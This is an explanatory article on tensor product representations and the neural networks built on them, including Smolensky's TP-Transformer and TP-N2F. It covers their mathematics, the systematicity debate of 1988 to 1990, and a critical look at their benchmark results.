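# Paul Smolensky's TP-Transformer and other neural networks built on tensor product representations

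## What is a tensor product representation, and why build one into a neural network?

A tensor product representation (TPR) encodes a structured object, such as a fraction, a sentence or a tree, as a single array of numbers that a neural network can process. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, developed the method in the late 1980s. For a long time, users chose the numbers by hand. From 2017 on, Smolensky, by then at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research, and various colleagues built networks that learn the numbers from data. Their best-known models, both from 2019, are the TP-Transformer, which answers mathematics questions, and TP-N2F, which turns problems stated in English into short programs.

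### Binding and unbinding

A neural network represents each symbol as a vector, a list of numbers. The easiest way to combine several symbols is to add their vectors, but the sum doesn't preserve their arrangement. If 3 is the vector (1, 2) and 7 is the vector (2, −1), their sum is (3, 1) for both 3/7 and 7/3, so no later computation on that sum can distinguish the two fractions.

Smolensky's remedy starts by splitting the fraction into positions and the things that occupy them. A position, such as numerator or denominator, is a *role*. Whatever occupies it is a *filler*. Giving the fillers vectors is ordinary practice; the new step is to give the roles vectors too. *Binding* a filler to its role means multiplying every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector, which yields a small matrix (the outer product, or tensor product, of the two). The TPR of the whole structure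 is the sum of these matrices:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ

Here fᵢ is the filler vector for role i, rᵢ is the role vector, and ᵀ transposes rᵢ into a row vector so that the product is a matrix.

*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a chosen role from the matrix T. Each role needs an unbinding vector whose inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying T by the unbinding vector cancels every other role's term in the sum and leaves the filler. For example, suppose the role vectors are (1, 0) for numerator and (1, 1) for denominator. The numerator's unbinding vector (a, b) must satisfy a = 1 and a + b = 0, so it is (1, −1). The denominator's must satisfy a = 0 and a + b = 1, so it is (0, 1).

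| Step | 3/7 | 7/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator binding (rows) | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (2, 0), (−1, 0) |
| Denominator binding (rows) | (2, 2), (−1, −1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| T, the sum (rows) | (3, 2), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (1, 2) |
| T times (1, −1) | (1, 2), which is 3 | (2, −1), which is 7 |
| T times (0, 1) | (2, −1), which is 7 | (1, 2), which is 3 |

The two fractions now have different codes, and we can recover each fraction's parts exactly from its code. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proved that exact recovery is always possible if each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The filler vectors don't have to be linearly independent. For n roles, linear independence requires role vectors at least n numbers long.

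Suppose we extend the scheme to mixed numbers such as 2 3/7 and give the whole-number part the role vector (0, 1). The denominator vector is then the sum of the other two, and no vector has inner product 1 with the numerator and 0 with both of the others. In such cases, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) use the pseudo-inverse, the closest available substitute, in *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced TP-N2F. For the numerator it gives (2/3, −1/3), which returns two thirds of the numerator's filler, plus a third of the denominator's, minus a third of the whole number's. This approximation is poor, but the space has only two dimensions. As Chen and colleagues point out, random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the approximation is often excellent.

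A simpler procedure skips the unbinding vectors and multiplies T by the role vector itself. Smolensky showed that this returns the right filler, up to scale, when the roles are at right angles. Otherwise the result also includes each wrong filler, with a weight relative to the right one of rⱼ·rᵢ divided by the squared length of rᵢ, so roles with similar vectors get their fillers mixed up. In the fraction example, that ratio is 1 for the numerator, and the procedure returns (3, 1), the same useless plain sum as at the start.

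A filler can itself be a structure, in which case binding repeats and the matrix becomes a larger array with three or more indices. One way to save space is to keep only the diagonal of the product, which amounts to multiplying the two vectors element by element (the Hadamard product). Smolensky noted that a 1980s system by David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton, which stored triples of letters, had in effect done this. The diagonal codes for 3/7 and 7/3 are (3, −1) and (3, 2). These are still distinct, but two numbers are not enough to recover two arbitrary fillers of two numbers each. The TP-Transformer also uses the Hadamard product, which saves space but loses information in the same way.

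### The argument over structure, 1988 to 1990

Tensor product representations came out of a debate about the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then usually called connectionist models, could not be a theory of thought because their representations do not contain other representations as parts. In a symbolic or "Classical" machine, the expression A&B literally contains A, and one rule covers every expression of the form P&Q. In a network, a node labelled A&B may excite a node labelled A, but neither node is part of the other. The labels help people read the diagram but play no role in how the network runs.

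Their main evidence was what they called systematicity. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. One would expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same parts, but not if each thought has no parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered giving a network features such as "John-agent" and "John-patient", but replied that if such features are atomic, they are no more related to each other than to "has-a-handle". They accepted that a network could implement a Classical machine, but argued that the Classical theory would then provide all the psychological explanation and the network would only be an account of the hardware.

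Smolensky wrote that his method "began as a response to this attack". A short conference version, Smolensky (1987), came out while the attack was still in press. The method directly addresses the objection about features. In a TPR, "John-agent" is the John vector times the agent vector rather than an atomic feature, and the same John vector goes into "John-patient". Smolensky also rejected the option of merely implementing a symbolic system, writing that such a network would be "just as brittle" as the original. He wanted vectors that have a useful symbolic description, combined with the usual soft, parallel processing of a neural network.

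In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin responded with two arguments in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (reprinted in 1991). The first was that the constituents of a TPR are not present in it, and something absent cannot cause anything. In the example above, the vector (1, 2) for 3 is not a row or a column of the matrix for 3/7, and appears only after somebody multiplies. The second was that systematicity must follow as a law from the architecture. It is not enough that a network *can* be systematic if someone wires it up that way. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, describes this as a principle of nomological necessity. Hadley added that if this analysis is correct, it is doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better.

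The exchange went on for years. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended Smolensky against the charge that connectionists must implement a Classical machine, while Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still arguing that the solution "still doesn't work". Smolensky seems plainly right that a network can be systematic, since a 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show it. The objection that nothing requires a network to be systematic is harder to answer. Smolensky replied that Classical theories don't explain systematicity either, but only stipulate it. That may be fair as philosophy, but it leaves open what a network will do when nobody has chosen its vectors.

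### Networks that learn their own roles

In 1990 Smolensky thought learning methods were too weak to discover such representations, at least in the short term, but by 2017 they were much stronger. *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (2017) describes a network trained to write captions for photographs. Qiuyuan Huang, Smolensky, Xiaodong He and Li Deng did the work at Microsoft Research with Dapeng Wu of the University of Florida.

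Huang and colleagues explain the idea with the sentences *Jay saw Kay* and *Kay saw Jay*. Adding up the word vectors gives the same result for both, but their TPRs differ because subject and object have different role vectors. Their network generates an image caption by unbinding one word at a time. It has two LSTMs, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step while updating an internal state. One LSTM holds a matrix that starts from the features of the image and represents the caption still to come. The other emits a vector at each step, and multiplying the matrix by this vector gives the vector of the next word. Huang and colleagues call the architecture "TPR-capable" because it allows the matrix to be a TPR and the emitted vector to be a true unbinding vector, but nothing in the training forces them to be.

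On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the network slightly beat an LSTM baseline on all six measures of caption quality. On BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with human captions, the network scored 0.305 and the LSTM 0.292. Huang and colleagues give one figure per model and no error bars.

Huang and colleagues sorted the emitted vectors into ten clusters. One cluster produced every first word of a caption and nothing else, and another did the same for second words. Others mostly matched a grammatical category: one produced nouns 88% of the time, and another produced spatial prepositions 72% of the time. Some clusters were mixed, such as one with 37% verbs and 36% prepositions, and the interpretation of all ten rests on inspecting just 100 captions by hand. Still, the network had learned partly interpretable roles, some positional and some grammatical, without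 being taught about nouns.

The captioning network only unbinds. Chen and colleagues describe TP-N2F as the first model, to their knowledge, to learn both binding and unbinding for a generation task. Kezhen Chen and Kenneth Forbus were at Northwestern University, and their co-authors Huang, Hamid Palangi, Smolensky and Jianfeng Gao were at Microsoft Research. Smolensky and Gao also worked on the TP-Transformer, with Roland Fernandez, Nebojsa Jojic, and Imanol Schlag and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. Schlag and Schmidhuber had already used TPRs for reasoning tasks in 2018.

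### The parts of a transformer

TP-N2F consists largely of LSTMs, whereas the TP-Transformer modifies the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

A transformer keeps one vector for each symbol of its input, so three for "3/7", and updates them in a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an *attention head* multiplies each symbol's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. To update the 7, the head takes the inner product of the 7's query with every symbol's key. It converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. If the 7's query matches the slash's key much better than the other keys, the result is mostly the slash's value.

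Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with different matrices, and combines their results. It then adds the combined result to the symbol's existing vector, a shortcut called a *residual connection*. Finally, a small network called the *feed-forward layer* processes each symbol's vector separately, with another residual connection around it.

Attention by itself ignores order, so the standard transformer adds a position vector to each symbol's vector at the input. Adding positions preserves less information than multiplying by them, because summing the results loses which symbol was in which position. For example, 3 + first + 7 + third equals 7 + first + 3 + third. This does little harm while the symbols' vectors are kept separate, as they mostly are in a transformer. But an attention head outputs a weighted sum of values, and the TP-Transformer multiplies that sum by a role vector.

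### The two claims

One argument for building TPRs into a network is that they should improve compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, or structures longer and deeper than any in the training data. Smolensky's slides *The Challenge of Compositionality for AI* (about 2022) claim that more compositional structure inside a network leads to more compositional generalization. According to the slides, neural networks are powerful because they use continuous vectors, which make learning possible, but they lack a strong bias toward encoding the world as parts within parts. Older symbolic AI had that bias, but its symbols were rigid and discrete. TPRs are meant to combine continuous vectors with the bias toward compositional structure.

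The fraction example suggests why this might work. The unbinding vector (1, −1) depends only on the roles, so it extracts the numerator of any fraction, including a numerator that never appeared in that position before. Whatever a network learns to do with numerators could then carry over to new ones. This assumes that training produces clean, reusable roles, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

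There was little doubt at the time that ordinary networks had trouble with this. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, cites several tests from 2018 to 2020 in which performance dropped substantially when known words appeared in new contexts or in longer sentences than in training. The networks tested were far smaller than current ones.

The other claim, which Microsoft Research made for both 2019 models, is interpretability. *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols* describes the models as "not completely opaque, unlike nearly all current AI systems", because they contain "neural symbols". Researchers could look up which roles a model had learned and which symbols filled them, and use this to explain its mistakes. Microsoft Research also promised that researchers could alter the activations directly to get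 a desired change in behavior, but conceded that its observations so far were "just initial steps".

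## How do the TP-Transformer and TP-N2F work?

The TP-Transformer adds one vector and one multiplication to each attention head and leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged. TP-N2F differs more from ordinary designs because it builds a full TPR of the English problem, and its decoder unbinds each program step from an array that training has to shape into a TPR.

### One attention head, step by step

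*Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as a graph. When the 7 in 3/7 attends to the slash, we can draw an arrow between the two symbols and label it with the number of the attention head, from 1 to 8. This gives only eight labels for relations. The TP-Transformer replaces the label with a role vector, or "relation vector", and each head computes a new one at every position.

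Write z_t for the vector at position t as it enters a layer. In the main model it has 512 numbers. Each of the eight heads multiplies z_t by four learned matrices, adding a learned constant each time, and so gets four vectors of 64 numbers: the usual query q_t, key k_t and value v_t, plus the role r_t. The head computes its attention weights α_{t,i} from the query and the keys in the usual way, after dividing each score by 8, the square root of 64, and averages the values with them:

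v̄_t = Σᵢ α_{t,i} vᵢ

So far this is plain attention. In TP-Attention, the average v̄_t counts as the filler, and the head multiplies it element by element with the role. A learned matrix W_h maps each head's product back to 512 numbers, and the layer adds up the heads (b_h is another learned constant):

output_t = Σ_h [ W_h (v̄_t^h ⊙ r_t^h) + b_h ]

If every role vector contained only ones, the TP-Transformer would be a plain transformer. The decoder, which writes the answer one character at a time, uses the same mechanism. The additional matrices increase the number of weights from 44.2 million to 49.1 million.

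The terms "filler" and "role" are used slightly differently here than in the earlier fraction example, where 7 was the filler of the denominator role. In the TP-Transformer, the filler is whatever a position retrieves. In Microsoft Research's example, the input is 2/5 + 3/7, and the query at the 5 matches the first slash. The filler is a description of that slash, and the role vector should stand for something like "second argument of". The layer adds this binding to those from the other seven heads, which makes a compressed TPR with eight constituents.

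At least in the encoder's last layer, the 64-number filler a head retrieves is close to a full description of the symbol it attends to, even though that symbol's vector has 512 numbers. Schlag and colleagues checked this by training a linear map (plus a constant) to reconstruct the full vector from one head's value. On 100 samples from that layer, the mean squared error was about 0.017 for the TP-Transformer and 0.009 for the plain transformer. Both errors are small compared with the vector's average squared entry, which normalization keeps near 1.

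If we hold the attention weights fixed, the multiplication also makes the output of TP-Attention quadratic in the layer's input. Ignoring the constants, doubling all the input vectors doubles the output of plain attention but quadruples the output of TP-Attention, because both v̄ and r double. Stacking layers can raise the degree further. A plain transformer can also compute non-linear functions, since its feed-forward layers are non-linear, but its attention only averages and adds.

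### Keeping only the diagonal

A full tensor product would give each head 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers instead of 64. If W_h had to map all of them back to 512, it would need about 2.1 million weights instead of 33,000. These matrices alone would have roughly 300 million weights across eight heads and the model's 18 attention layers. Schlag and colleagues write that training with the full product was infeasible unless they shrank the vectors, and the feasible sizes proved too small for the task.

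The TP-Transformer's designers cared most about giving a/b and b/a different codes, and the Hadamard product still does this. The difference between the codes is (a − b) ⊙ (r_n − r_d), where r_n and r_d are the numerator and denominator roles. It is zero only if, in every entry, either the fillers or the roles match, which is unlikely with 64 entries. The diagonals for 3/7 and 7/3 differed even with only two entries.

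Unbinding, however, can't recover the numerator and denominator from the diagonal alone. With the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1), a numerator (a, b) over a denominator (c, d) gives the diagonal (a + c, d), which omits b and keeps a and c only as a sum. For example, a numerator of (0, 5) over a denominator of (3, −1) gives (3, −1), the same code as 3/7.

Schlag and colleagues argue that the loss can still be as small as 64 numbers allow. Suppose a head computed the full matrix v̄rᵀ and then had to summarize it in 64 numbers. A good summary would preserve the directions in which these matrices vary most across positions and inputs. Schlag and colleagues write each of these directions as a product of a vector m_c on the filler side and a vector n_c on the role side. The matrix's coordinate along that direction is then the product of two numbers, (m_c·v̄)(n_c·r). The list of all 64 coordinates is the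 Hadamard product of Mᵀv̄ and Nᵀr, where M and N have the m_c and n_c as columns. Since v̄ and r already come out of learned matrices, training can absorb M and N into those matrices. A network that only multiplies element by element could therefore learn the best summary directly.

The algebra is correct, but it relies on the assumption that the best directions have this product form, which isn't always true. With vectors of two numbers, the most useful single number to keep might be v₁r₁ + v₂r₂, which can't be written as a weighted sum of the v's times a weighted sum of the r's. "Optimal" here therefore means optimal among summaries of that form. The claim is also only that such weights exist, and training may or may not find them.

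In 2019, Schlag and colleagues expected the full product to improve both performance and interpretability once computers could handle it. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, built an attention layer that uses full products. Each object is a TPR of its attributes, such as color and shape, and the memory stores the tensor product of every object with itself. To find the shape of the yellow object, the layer unbinds "color", weights each object by how well the result matches yellow, and then unbinds "shape" from the weighted sum. But an object represented by D numbers takes up D² numbers in memory. The experiments also use a single layer on small tasks with attributes supplied by hand, so the 2019 prediction remains untested on problems like the original ones.

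### Does plain attention confuse (a/b)/(c/d) with (a/d)/(c/b)?

The main theoretical argument for TP-Attention concerns nested structures. Schlag and colleagues consider a stripped-down transformer with one head per layer, residual connections, and no feed-forward layers, normalization or constants. Given (a/b)/(c/d), suppose that in one layer position a attends only to b, and c attends only to d. Writing f for the head's linear maps, the results are

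a + f(b) and c + f(d).

In the next layer, some position e attends to a and c equally, with weight ½ each. What it retrieves depends only on the sum

a + c + f(b) + f(d).

Starting from (a/d)/(c/b) gives the same sum, so position e doesn't record which denominator belonged to which numerator. This is the problem with adding vectors described at the start of the previous section, but at a higher level.

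TP-Attention turns the sum into a + c + f(b) ⊙ r_a + f(d) ⊙ r_c, where r_a and r_c are the roles computed at positions a and c. For example, if b is 3 and d is 7, with the vectors used earlier, and f leaves them unchanged, plain attention contributes (3, 1) for both structures. With roles (1, 0) at a and (1, 1) at c, TP-Attention contributes (3, −1) for one structure and (3, 2) for the other. This works only if the two roles differ, which is possible but not guaranteed.

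Schlag and colleagues concede that a standard transformer could use other heads or non-linear maps to resolve the ambiguity, though they thought it "uncertain how the network might achieve a clean separation". Both solutions are easy to construct. If position e uses one head to retrieve from a and another to retrieve from c, the two heads apply different matrices, which serve as the roles, so swapping b with d changes the result.

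A feed-forward layer can also separate the structures by acting on a + f(b) and c + f(d) before they are added. For example, suppose a = b = 1 and c = d = −1, f leaves numbers unchanged, and the feed-forward layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The original pairing gives 2 and −2, which the layer turns into 2 and 0, so the sum is 2. The swapped pairing gives 0 and 0, so the sum is 0. Even in the stripped-down model, attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of ½ and ½ would generally separate the structures.

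Experiments also provide evidence that plain transformers learn to keep such pairings apart. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one from scratch on 17-line programs made of assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q. It had to report the value of a queried variable by following chains of up to four assignments and ignoring distracting ones, and it got over 99.9% of held-out programs right. To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues replaced the output of individual heads with what those heads produce when the starting number is different, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. Various heads in layers 6 to 9 carried the value along the chain, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the position of the answer.

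These programs aren't nested fractions, and until about training step 14,000 the network relied on shortcuts such as picking the number in the first line, which gave it 56% accuracy. But it eventually learned to bind variables to values with no role vectors built in. *I Walk the Line* (2026) cites similar findings for vision, language and multimodal transformers. The ambiguity argument therefore identifies a limit of one simplified network, though role vectors might still make the separation easier to learn.

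### Roles and gates

Neural networks already multiplied vectors element by element before 2019. LSTMs, the step-by-step networks in the captioning model described earlier, use *gates*, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each entry in another vector gets through. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that role vectors resemble gates. The numbers in a role vector aren't limited to that range, so they can amplify an entry or flip its sign as well as reduce it. Schlag and colleagues contrast their model with the Gated Transformer-XL, also from 2019, which gates the output of the attention layer as a whole, whereas TP-Attention multiplies inside each head, before the heads' results are added.

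That is a real difference in design, but it doesn't make the vector a role. The head computes r_t from the same z_t that supplies the query, and z_t mixes information about what a symbol is and where it stands. The formula doesn't force r_t to encode structure or v̄_t to encode content. A skeptic could describe the TP-Transformer as a transformer with a gate on every head without contradicting the equations. The role interpretation therefore depends on what the trained vectors encode.

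### Choosing roles from a dictionary

In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) adapted the TP-Transformer to summarize articles and changed its design to make the roles more likely to represent structure. They point out that the roles for three-digit numbers could be specified by hand as ones, tens and hundreds, but that language has too many kinds of structure for this. They also didn't want the network to compute role vectors without restriction, as the 2019 version did.

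Their solution gives each layer a learned dictionary of 50 role vectors, each scaled to length 1. For every symbol, each of the eight heads computes weights over the dictionary and takes the weighted average, and the layer joins the eight results end to end. They hoped that a small set of discrete roles would encode syntax and the continuous fillers would encode meaning. The weights could blend many roles, but in training over 90% of the weight distributions put more than 0.98 on a single one, so the roles became nearly discrete without any rule forcing them to. Each head has only 50 roles to choose from, but the eight heads together allow about 39 trillion combinations.

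Jiang and colleagues also changed the binding formula. With F for the filler and R for the role, it became

R ⊙ F + F.

The added F is a residual connection around the multiplication. *Structural Biases for Improving Transformers on Translation into Morphologically Rich Languages* (Soulos, Rao and colleagues, 2022) makes the same addition to a translation model with continuous roles and explains why. Where an entry of the role is near 0, the product is near 0 too, so whatever attention retrieved there is lost. The gradient, which is used to adjust the weights during training, also vanishes on its way back to the filler. Adding F preserves both the retrieved information and the gradient.

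The new formula equals F ⊙ (1 + R), so binding changes the filler only slightly. A role vector of length 1 with 64 entries typically has entries of about ⅛ in size, so binding usually changes each entry of the filler by about 12%. F is now the combined output of all heads plus the layer's previous input, so the multiplication comes after the heads are added. This is also the order in the gated transformer from which Schlag and colleagues had distinguished their own model. The case for discrete, reusable roles is stronger for the 2021 model than for its predecessor, but the case that it binds each retrieved item separately is weaker.

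### TP-N2F: from a word problem to a program

TP-N2F works on problems short enough to afford the full tensor product. In one problem that Chen and colleagues take from MathQA, a collection of about 37,000 mathematics word problems, subtracting 20 from 60 percent of an unknown number leaves 88, and the task is to find that number. The numbers in the text become n0 = 20, n1 = 60 and n2 = 88. The model has to output a program, which is a sequence of relational tuples, each an operation with its arguments:

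| Step | Tuple | Result |
|---|---|---|
| #0 | (add, n0, n2) | 108 |
| #1 | (divide, n1, const100) | 0.6 |
| #2 | (divide, #0, #1) | 180 |

The order of arguments matters. Swapping them in the last step gives about 0.0056 instead of 180.

Chen and colleagues' encoder uses two LSTMs to read the problem word by word. At each word, the Filler-LSTM computes weights over a learned dictionary of 150 filler vectors, and the Role-LSTM does the same over 50 role vectors. Both sharpen their weights so that one entry tends to dominate. Because there are fewer roles than fillers, each role must serve more words, which should encourage roles to represent general functions, such as grammatical ones. The filler has 30 numbers and the role has 20, so their tensor product is a 30 × 20 matrix. Both LSTMs receive this matrix as their state for the next word, so each choice of filler depends partly on earlier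 roles, and vice versa.

The sum of the word matrices is a TPR of the whole problem. A small mapping network, which Chen and colleagues call the Reasoning MLP, converts it into the decoder's starting state. This network is one linear layer followed by a function that squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and adding more layers didn't help.

The decoder is a third LSTM, with attention over the individual word matrices, and it produces one tuple per step. Its state H is an array with three indices, and the decoder treats it as if it had the form

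H = a₁ ⊗ r ⊗ p₁ + a₂ ⊗ r ⊗ p₂.

In the first step of the example, a₁ and a₂ are the vectors for n0 and n2, r is the vector for "add", and p₁ and p₂ stand for "first argument" and "second argument". The role of n0 is "first argument of add", which is itself a binding of the operation to a position.

Unbinding takes two steps. The decoder first multiplies H by the unbinding vectors for the positions, p₁′ and p₂′, which training sets once for all tuples:

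H · p₁′ = a₁ ⊗ r and H · p₂′ = a₂ ⊗ r.

It adds these two matrices and applies a learned linear map to get r′, the unbinding vector for the operation. Multiplying each matrix by r′ then leaves the argument:

(a₁ ⊗ r) · r′ = a₁ and (a₂ ⊗ r) · r′ = a₂.

The decoder converts r′, a₁ and a₂ into probabilities over the possible operations and arguments, picks the most likely ones, and feeds the resulting tuple into the next step.

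Earlier work, including Schlag and Schmidhuber's 2018 model, encoded a tuple as r ⊗ a₁ ⊗ a₂. That scheme needs another index for every additional argument, and recovering one argument requires knowing the others. In the experiments on Lisp programs, each operation vector has 30 numbers, each argument vector 20, and each position vector 5. A function with three arguments would take 30 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 240,000 numbers under the old scheme and takes 30 × 20 × 5 = 3,000 under the new one.

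The decoder can only produce tuples of a fixed shape, with an operation in the first slot and arguments in the others. For MathQA, Chen and colleagues used hand-written rules to rewrite operations with three arguments as pairs of arguments, and padded operations with only one. So some of the structure in the output comes from the format, regardless of what the model's internal vectors do.

### In what sense the decoder's state is a TPR

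The encoder's matrix is a TPR by construction, but the decoder's LSTM has to be trained to produce a state H that is one. Chen and colleagues offer a proof that H is a TPR if training succeeds.

It runs as follows for a matrix H and linearly independent unbinding vectors uᵢ. Suppose that Huᵢ = fᵢ for each i, so that unbinding returns the right fillers. Extend the uᵢ to a basis of the space and take the matching role vectors, each with inner product 1 with its own unbinding vector and 0 with the rest. Any matrix is a sum of terms vₖrₖᵀ over these role vectors. Multiplying by uᵢ picks out vᵢ, which must therefore equal fᵢ. The remaining terms form a matrix Z that gives zero when multiplied by any of the uᵢ, and so

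H = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ + Z.

The proof is correct, but it shows less than it might seem to, because every matrix is the TPR of some fillers plus a remainder. For example, if an arbitrary matrix has rows (5, 2, 9) and (−1, 4, 7), the unbinding vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) return its first two columns, (5, −1) and (2, 4). The matrix is then the TPR of those two fillers plus a remainder Z made of the third column. Successful training also shows that the network's fillers lead to the right program, but that is more a fact about the output than about how the network organizes its state.

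Z can also be large. In the MathQA model, the position vectors have five dimensions and the decoder unbinds only two positions, so three dimensions are free to hold anything. Unbinding does not read that part of H, but the LSTM passes all of H to its next step. The LSTM may well store information there about the rest of the program, since it has to keep that information somewhere. The second unbinding also leaves a remainder, which can affect even the current tuple because the decoder computes r′ from the two full matrices it is about to unbind.

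## Do these models outperform plain networks, including on new combinations?

Networks with learned role vectors usually score slightly higher than plain networks on the benchmarks their designers chose. A model whose designers also fixed its operations by hand outperforms plain networks by much more on new combinations.

### The Mathematics Dataset

The main test of the TP-Transformer is the Mathematics Dataset, which Saxton and colleagues released in 2019. It has 56 modules of computer-generated problems, ranging from arithmetic to calculus and probability. One question is "Calculate 66.6*12.14.", and an answer is correct only if it matches 808.524 character for character. The interpolation test contains new problems like those in training. The extrapolation test, which covers only some modules, has problems that go beyond the training data, for example with larger numbers or more terms.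 Schlag and colleagues pooled 120 million training problems from all modules and trained each model for a million steps.

| Model | Weights | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 44.2M | 86.60% | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1M | 89.01% | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0M | 87.53% | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0M | 86.33% | 79.02% | 54.71% |

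The full TP-Transformer scores 2.38 points higher than the plain transformer on interpolation and 1.39 points higher on extrapolation, but it also has 11% more weights. Version B, which has slightly narrower layers, is the closest match in size. It scores about one point higher than the plain transformer on interpolation and 1.24 points lower on extrapolation.

Version C is the best evidence for role vectors. Its feed-forward layers are a quarter of the usual width, so it has about a third fewer weights than the plain transformer, yet it performs about as well. However, Schlag and colleagues didn't shrink a plain transformer in the same way, so the standard feed-forward layers may have been larger than the task required. Saxton and colleagues' 30-million-weight transformer scored 76% and 50%, but they trained it for half as many steps and with different settings.

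The extrapolation scores are hard to interpret. The smallest TP-Transformer scored highest and the middle-sized one lowest, and the gap between them is almost twice the 1.39-point gain over the plain transformer. Schlag and colleagues report one score per model and don't show how much scores vary across training runs, so that gain could be luck.

All four models score about 7 points lower on the interpolation test than on the training problems. If the role vectors had produced more reusable knowledge, one would expect this gap to shrink. They therefore seem to have improved the test score by helping the network fit its training data. Longer training helped about as much as role vectors did. In a preliminary experiment with two million steps, the TP-Transformer reached at least 84.24% on interpolation.

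These older scores come from small networks trained on a single dataset, and general language models now work on much harder mathematics. The scores are still useful for comparing two designs under similar conditions.

### Roles or just multiplication?

Gating the output of attention also helps in large language models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of adding gates, including in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the notation used earlier for one attention head, the two operations are

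TP-Attention: v̄_t ⊙ (W z_t + b)

Gated attention: v̄_t ⊙ σ(W z_t)

where σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Both compute the multiplier at the querying position, and both apply it before a learned matrix maps the result back to full width. The main difference is again that the entries of a role vector aren't limited to that range.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* attributes the improvement to non-linearity and sparsity. In a plain head, one matrix produces the values and another processes their weighted sum. Only averaging happens between them, so the two matrices amount to a single linear map. That map is fairly restricted because everything has to pass through the head's short vector. A non-linear gate between the matrices lets the head compute more than a linear map can.

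The gates are sparse, meaning that most of their values are close to zero, so each position discards much of what it retrieved. The gated models also no longer had an "attention sink", where the first few tokens receive a disproportionate share of the attention.

The non-linearity argument also applies to TP-Attention, which multiplies in the same place. The sparsity argument may not, since nothing pushes role vectors toward zero. Neither argument depends on fillers or roles. Schlag and colleagues didn't include a gated transformer of equal size as a control on the Mathematics Dataset, so their result is modest evidence that the multiplication is useful, and weaker evidence that it's useful because it binds fillers to roles.

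### Programs from word problems

Chen and colleagues tested TP-N2F on the MathQA word problems. Operation accuracy is the share of problems for which the generated program exactly matches the reference program. Execution accuracy is the share for which running the program gives the correct multiple-choice answer.

| Model | Operation accuracy | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, as originally published | 59.4% | 51.9% |
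| LSTM, tuned | 66.97% | 54.0% |
| LSTM encoder, TPR decoder | 68.21% | 54.61% |
| TPR encoder, LSTM decoder | 68.84% | 54.61% |
| TP-N2F | 71.89% | 55.95% |

The two mixed models are ablations, versions with one component replaced to see how much it contributes. Either TPR component alone adds between one and two points of operation accuracy to the tuned LSTM, while both add almost five, which suggests that the components work better together. But tuning the ordinary LSTM added more than seven points, so comparing against an untuned LSTM would have made the TPRs look much more effective than they are.

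Final-answer accuracy improves by only about two points. For about 30% of the problems, the script that runs the programs returns a wrong answer even for the reference program, which limits the gain from generating better programs. The test set has roughly 3,000 problems, so each execution score has a standard error of about 0.9 points from sampling alone.

On AlgoLisp, a collection of programming tasks described in English, TP-N2F's programs passed all test cases for 84.02% of the tasks. The best rival, which instead has a pre-trained decoder built for tree-shaped programs, did almost as well at 83.80%. About 10% of the AlgoLisp data is noisy, and with the faulty test problems removed, the two models scored 93.48% and 92.98%. An LSTM with attention scored only 67.54% on the full test set. TP-N2F's decoder contributed more to this improvement than its encoder, since a model with only a TPR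 decoder scored 75.31% and one with only a TPR encoder scored 72.28%.

Neither task's baselines included a transformer, although transformers were already two years old in 2019. The results show that TPRs improved on LSTMs, but not whether TP-N2F would have beaten a plain transformer.

### Summaries and translations

The original TP-Transformer of 2019, which uses continuous roles, was worse than a plain transformer at summarizing. Jiang and colleagues trained both models, and their own version with discrete roles, from scratch on four collections: BBC articles, instructions from the WikiHow website, scientific papers, and news from CNN and the Daily Mail. The original came last on all four. The discrete-role version beat the plain transformer on three and fell slightly behind it on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. On the BBC articles, the discrete-role version scored 35.84 on ROUGE-1, which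 measures word overlap with a human-written summary, compared with 34.46 for the plain transformer and 32.01 for the original.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that continuous roles don't suit summarization. But their model also multiplies at a different point than the 2019 design and, unlike that design, adds the filler back afterward. Since that addition protects information and gradients, it may matter more than making the roles discrete.

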